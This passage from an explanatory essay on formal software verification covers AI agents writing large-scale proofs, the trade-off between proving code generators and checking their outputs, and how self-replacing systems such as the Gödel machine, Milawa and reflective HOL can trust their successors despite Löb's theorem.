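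Larger projects are still expensive. Paradigm reports $150,000 of model time for its Solidus backend, a figure that excludes the cost of the people who guided the agents. Paradigm expected models to handle such a project without human guidance by the end of 2026.

By autumn 2026, developers were applying proof to many existing programs at once. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with its partner Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Anthropic says such proofs used to take years of expert effort.

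The properties proved were narrower than the correctness of a compiler. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 small test programs that pass arbitrary input to the libraries. They show that each program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion, on inputs under 64 megabytes. A library could meet this standard and still decode every image into the wrong colours. Proving such a narrow property helps explain the scale of the work, because "exits normally" means the same thing for every library, while a proof of a compiler needs a definition of everything its source language can do.

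Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) worked with a more demanding specification in *AlphaProof Code*, where agents proved security properties of the library behind the messaging service Signal. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof, more than 13 times what the seL4 project had accumulated by 2014. The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and definitions of the processor's instructions. The prover agents worked on their own, but people guided the agent that wrote the specifications.

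### Whether the gap will last

Kleppmann expects cheaper proofs to change the economics of verification completely, making it affordable for much more software. This doesn't settle whether to prove generators or checkers. Rinard thinks checking will keep its advantage even as agents improve, because a checked optimisation needs no proof of its own. He also expects this advantage to be greater for harder optimisations, such as register allocation. Still, after the comparison, he completed fully proved versions of two harder optimisations, including lazy code motion, which moves calculations so that a program doesn't repeat them unnecessarily.

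Rinard is probably right about the ratio, but the break-even formula depends on the difference between the two costs. If the price of model use falls to a tenth, the proved version of constant propagation costs $49 and the checked one $4. The ratio stays the same, but few developers would base a decision on a $45 difference. They would still notice the supervisor's time, which falls only if agents need less guidance.

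The work of writing specifications makes the ratio matter even less. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, specifying and modelling the system becomes the bottleneck. Both approaches need that work, since a checker's correctness theorem refers to the same specification as a generator's. Rinard's ratios exclude it because Axon's languages already had formal definitions. If the specification for a new task took 40 hours to write and review, adding those hours to both versions of constant propagation would reduce the ratio of active time from 8.3 to 1.2.

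If proofs took less work, proved generators could also become faster. Rinard believes that with enough work, the proved optimisations could run nearly as fast as the checked ones do without their certificates. On the slowest benchmark program, constant propagation would then take about 25 milliseconds instead of 4,127, and each compilation would save the 405 milliseconds that the checked version spends on its certificate. These savings would make up for the original 30,600 seconds of extra work after roughly 76,000 compilations, although the better algorithms would need further proofs. Checkers can also get faster, as Axon's did with its quick route for common cases, and a proof would then save less time.

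## When the generator changes, or produces its own successor

A correctness proof applies to one particular program. When a developer adds a rule to a proved generator, someone must repair the proof before it applies to the new version, so "once" means once per version. If the generator changed for every input, the developer would need one proof per output. Each proof would also be harder than checking that output, because it would have to cover every possible input instead of just the one used.

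When a program changes, how much of its proof needs repair depends on how the proof is organised. Davis and Myreen (2015), in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, describe Milawa, a theorem prover written in Lisp, in which many small functions build pieces of proofs. For each function, the developers proved that its result is well formed, has the right conclusion and uses only valid steps. Proofs about other functions rely on these three facts rather than on the function's code. A developer can therefore rewrite a function to produce a shorter derivation and repair only the proof of its three facts. If an edit changes what the function guarantees, every proof that relied on the old guarantee also needs repair.

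Automation also helps. Davis (2006), in *Designing a trustworthy, extensible proof checker for formal systems verification*, argues that a prover should follow large steps on its own so that proofs can keep up with changes in a system's design. A proof that names every small step breaks when one of them changes, but an instruction such as "split into cases and simplify" may still work.

If the checker is proved and the generator is not, most of this upkeep disappears, as it did when Axon's agent changed the register heuristic. More proof work is needed only when the specification or the checker changes.

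### What a generator may change

A compiler pass rewrites other people's programs and leaves itself alone, so one theorem covers all its outputs, however many there are.

A fixed generator can also change parts of the system that runs it. Suppose a server contains a proved constant-folding pass and applies it to its own request-handling code. The theorem covers this code like any other, so each new version behaves like the previous one and, by induction, like the original. This holds as long as the pass cannot overwrite itself or the tools that run it. The server should also switch to the new code between requests, because a compiler's theorem usually compares the two programs' runs from the start.

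Updates that change behaviour need more than this. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, imagine an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with a new version. It could accept an update only if the update comes with a proof that it is safe until the next replacement. The system would also compare the texts of the two versions, and reject the update unless it either removes the replacement mechanism, which includes the proof checker, or leaves it unchanged. Every update then needs its own proof, but people have to establish just once that the checker accepts only valid proofs and that valid proofs have true conclusions.

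The hardest case is a generator whose outputs include new generators or new checkers. Even this case is easy if the successor behaves exactly like the original. For example, a constant-folding pass written in the language it optimises can optimise itself. The new pass gives the same output as the original for every input, so it is sound without a new proof, but it cannot simplify anything the original could not. One can require a separate proof for a successor that does something new, as Paradigm does in its competition to rewrite the Solidus compiler. A single proof, made in advance and covering every successor the system will ever adopt, would be more convenient.

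### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a theoretical design for a system that may rewrite any part of its own code. It starts with an ordinary problem solver and a program that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe the hardware, the starting code, whatever its designers know about the environment, and a utility function u, which typically measures expected future reward. The search program produces pairs, each consisting of a replacement program and a proof. The machine switches to the replacement only when it has proved a theorem of roughly this form:

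u(switch to the new program at time t) > u(keep the current program at time t)

The theorem specifies a time, t, because the machine's state changes while it searches and checks. If too little time remains before t, the machine does not switch.

Keeping the current program means continuing the search, so the right-hand side of the inequality already accounts for any better replacement the search might find later. A replacement passes only if adopting it now is better than waiting. Schmidhuber therefore calls each change globally optimal, given the axioms and assuming they are consistent. In a relaxed version, ≥ replaces >, and the machine also accepts changes that are only as good as waiting.

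Some of these theorems may be easy to prove. If a replacement doubles the speed of part of the proof search and takes little time to install, the machine can prove that switching is better without calculating either utility. But it has to ignore any improvement that it cannot prove, and one can construct environments in which it never proves any. Schmidhuber argues that this should not worry us, because people could not do much without a proof either. But developers often adopt improvements based on tests, as Rinard did with the new register heuristic.

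The Gödel machine needs a new proof for every change, so it checks its outputs, which are programs, one by one. Each proof must also account for later rewrites, since the new program may rewrite itself.

### Adding proved rules to a proof checker

Proof checkers are a more manageable example because their specification is simply that they should accept only valid proofs. Davis and Schwartz (1977), in *Metamathematical Extensibility for Theorem Verifiers and Proof-Checkers*, designed a checker that users can extend with new rules of inference. (This is the logician Martin Davis, not Jared Davis, who developed Milawa.) Harrison quotes their objection that tactics only combine existing rules, so that "no really new inference rule can be adjoined".

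In their system, a rule R is a finite test that looks at some premises A₁, …, Aₙ and a conclusion B. Before the checker adopts R, the user has to prove a "justifying sentence":

for all A₁, …, Aₙ, B: R accepts (A₁, …, Aₙ, B) and every Aᵢ is provable ⟹ B is provable

In words, anything the rule derives from provable premises was already provable. For example, a rule could test algebraic identities by calculation, so that (a + b)² = a² + 2ab + b² takes one step instead of a long derivation. Davis and Schwartz conjectured that such rules would make the proofs of many statements much shorter, but they could not prove a general result.

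Milawa put this idea into practice. Its kernel has 1,700 lines of Lisp and begins with a checker that accepts only the most basic steps of its logic. A command called "switch" replaces the current checker with a new one, N, but only after the user has proved the following claim with the current checker:

for all x: N accepts x ⟹ there is a proof p with the same conclusion as x that the original checker accepts

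One of the first new rules turns "A or B" into "B or A". The original checker has no such rule, but it has two others. It accepts ¬A ∨ A ("not A, or A") for any A, and from A ∨ B and ¬A ∨ C it allows the conclusion B ∨ C. These are enough:

1. A ∨ B (given)
2. ¬A ∨ A (first rule)
3. B ∨ A (second rule applied to lines 1 and 2, with A in place of C)

The second-level checker accepts the swap as a single step and tests only that the two sides have changed places. To justify this, the developers wrote a function that takes any proof of A ∨ B and extends it to a proof of B ∨ A using the lines above. They then proved that the original checker accepts the result. Any second-level proof can therefore be translated into basic steps, starting with its innermost parts. Nobody has to carry out the translation, because the developers' proof shows that it would succeed.

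The second level adds 26 rules like this one. The formal proof that it is safe contains 421 definitions and 4,188 theorems and takes up 1.7 gigabytes, although about 80% of the definitions and theorems come from general libraries. Nine further levels add rules for equality, splitting into cases and rewriting, and the eleventh level accepts a whole series of tactics as one step. The developers could not go straight to the eleventh level, because a proof in basic steps that it is safe would have been far too large. Each level shortens the proofs needed for the next. The complete process involves 2,081 definitions and 13,563 theorems, with 8.4 gigabytes of proofs.

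To show the effect, Davis and Myreen had Milawa prove the same theorem at different levels. Size is measured in Lisp pairs, the basic unit of Lisp data:

| Level | Size of proof (million pairs) | Time to check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | construction failed after using 25 gigabytes | – |
| 2 | 8,289 | 8.7 hours |
| 3 | 4,310 | 1.5 hours |
| 7 | 222 | 31 minutes |
| 11 | 27 | 2.7 minutes |

The eleventh-level proof is about 300 times smaller than the second-level one, which supports Davis and Schwartz's conjecture for at least one substantial theorem. The claim that Milawa requires for a new checker does not guarantee smaller proofs. Davis and Myreen point out that a checker rejecting every proof would also be safe to install, but useless.

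### Löb's theorem

Milawa's claim compares what two checkers can prove and does not involve truth. If both checkers use the same logic, the old one cannot prove what might seem a more natural claim, that everything the new one proves is true. This follows from a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955.

Let T be a consistent logical system that includes ordinary arithmetic, and let □P stand for "T proves P". Löb's theorem is:

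if T proves (□P ⟹ P), then T proves P

In words, T can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only when it can prove P itself. The proof uses Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, according to which no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency:

1. Suppose T proves □P ⟹ P. Add "not P" to T as an extra axiom.
2. In the enlarged system P is false, so □P must be false too. The enlarged system therefore proves that T does not prove P.
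3. This amounts to proving that the enlarged system is consistent, because "not P" contradicts T only if T proves P.
4. By Gödel's theorem, a system that proves its own consistency is inconsistent. So "not P" does contradict T, which means that T proves P.

Suppose that a generator adopts a successor G′ whenever T proves that G′ is sound. To prove once, in T, that every successor it adopts will be sound, we need T to prove, for every G′, that if T proves G′ sound, then G′ is sound. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this implication only for those G′ that it can already prove sound. If T could prove it for every G′, it would also prove that faulty generators are sound. LessWrong's *Tiling agents* calls this the Löbian obstacle. "Tiling" refers to agents that create similar agents, which then create more.

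The obstacle arises only when a system has to justify all its future successors from within its own logic. People can still prove successors sound one at a time. In 2026, the Lean translation of CompCert and the Solidus compiler both improved in this way, with each new version proved against the same theorem while Lean's kernel stayed fixed. People who trust Lean's logic can also assume that whatever it proves is true, as they do whenever they rely on a Lean proof.

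Milawa avoids this problem because its claim is only that a proof exists. The old checker can establish this by reasoning about the translation into basic steps, without assuming that provable statements are true. But this means no later checker can prove a theorem that the first could not.

Even this approach needs an assumption from outside the system. Davis and Schwartz's checker can verify the justifying sentence for each new rule, but it cannot prove the general theorem that no series of accepted rules will ever make anything new provable. When the checker applies a new rule, the justifying sentence shows only that the system proves "there is a proof of B". To conclude that such a proof exists, one has to assume that the system never proves that a number with some checkable property exists when none does. An inconsistent system proves everything, so this assumption implies that the system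 is consistent, which by Gödel's theorem it cannot prove.

Davis and Myreen therefore used HOL4, a different proof assistant with a stronger logic, to prove that Milawa accepts only true statements, whichever new checkers its users install. The theorem also covers the 8,200 machine instructions of the Lisp system that runs Milawa. This single proof covers an open-ended series of successors, and it works because HOL4 is outside the series.

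### Trusting successors at the price of a stronger assumption

HOL4 implements higher-order logic, or HOL. Fallenstein and Kumar used it to study what HOL can prove about a copy of itself. They built the copy inside HOL and derived results of this form:

if the inner HOL proves φ, then φ

Löb's theorem makes this impossible in general without a further assumption. Fallenstein and Kumar assumed that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists, which is an uncountable infinity too large to reach from smaller sets by taking all the subsets of a set or by combining a smaller number of sets. A collection of this size can serve as a universe in which every statement of the inner HOL has a meaning. Earlier work had shown that whatever the inner HOL proves is true in such a universe. Fallenstein and Kumar added a program that takes a statement φ and proves that it means the same inside the universe as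 outside.

Set theorists often study this assumption, but HOL cannot prove it, and proofs in the inner HOL cannot use it. A successor that reasons in the inner HOL can therefore prove less than its predecessor and could not justify its own successor in the same way. This matters for the operating system if its updates may also change the replacement mechanism.

The solution is to make the assumption depend on the number of updates. Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, and any updates it permits, behave safely for t updates. Let L(t) mean that there is a chain of t strongly inaccessible cardinals, each larger than the one before. The system accepts a new version v only with a proof of

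for all t: L(t) ⟹ Safe(t, v)

Passing from "provable" to "true" takes one more cardinal, so the system can conclude only

for all t: L(t + 1) ⟹ Safe(t, v)

Suppose people have verified the first version, v₀, apart from its replacement mechanism. Then v₀ is safe for t + 1 updates if every version it accepts is safe for the remaining t. This gives L(t + 1) ⟹ Safe(t + 1, v₀), which has the same form as the statement that v₀ requires of its successors, so a successor can use the same argument about the versions that follow it. Each additional update needs one more cardinal, so three updates need a chain of three cardinals. Chains of every finite length exist if there is a still larger infinity, called a Mahlo cardinal.

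These assumptions become part of the trusted base. An error in the definition of "safe" is probably a greater practical risk than a flaw in this part of set theory. A prover built this way would also have an advantage over Milawa, because a new checker would only have to be sound and so could prove theorems that the old one could not.

Fallenstein and Kumar left building a self-replacing system for future work. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a note from the research institute where Fallenstein worked, reports that the implementation ran into difficulties that earlier theory had not made obvious. The most important difficulty came from polymorphism, the feature of HOL that lets one definition apply to many types of data.

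Some later research on successors has moved away from proof. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study agents that choose actions by expected utility, because Löb's theorem does not obstruct agents that reason with probabilities. They sketch conditions under which such agents keep their properties over time. Their results concern idealised decision-makers and do not replace a machine-checked proof about a generator.

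### Changes that these proofs do not reach

The methods for proving a generator or its successors correct apply when a change is a program transformation and someone has stated what the result must satisfy. They do not cover retraining a neural network, because the network's general behaviour has no formal specification. One could prove that the training program follows its algorithm exactly, or that an optimised version produces the same weights, but both theorems would still hold if the training made the model worse.

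A proof of soundness also cannot show that a change in behaviour is an improvement, only that the new version still meets the old specification. If an edit is meant to change what counts as a correct output, someone has to write a new specification, and no proof can show that it is the one people wanted. To check for gains in speed, developers rely on measurements, as Paradigm does in its competition.

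The Gödel machine tries to prove that a change is an improvement, but the proof relies on a utility function and axioms about the environment, both written by the machine's designers. If those axioms describe a server's requests as mostly short when most are long, the machine could prove that a rewrite will speed up the server, adopt it, and make the server slower.
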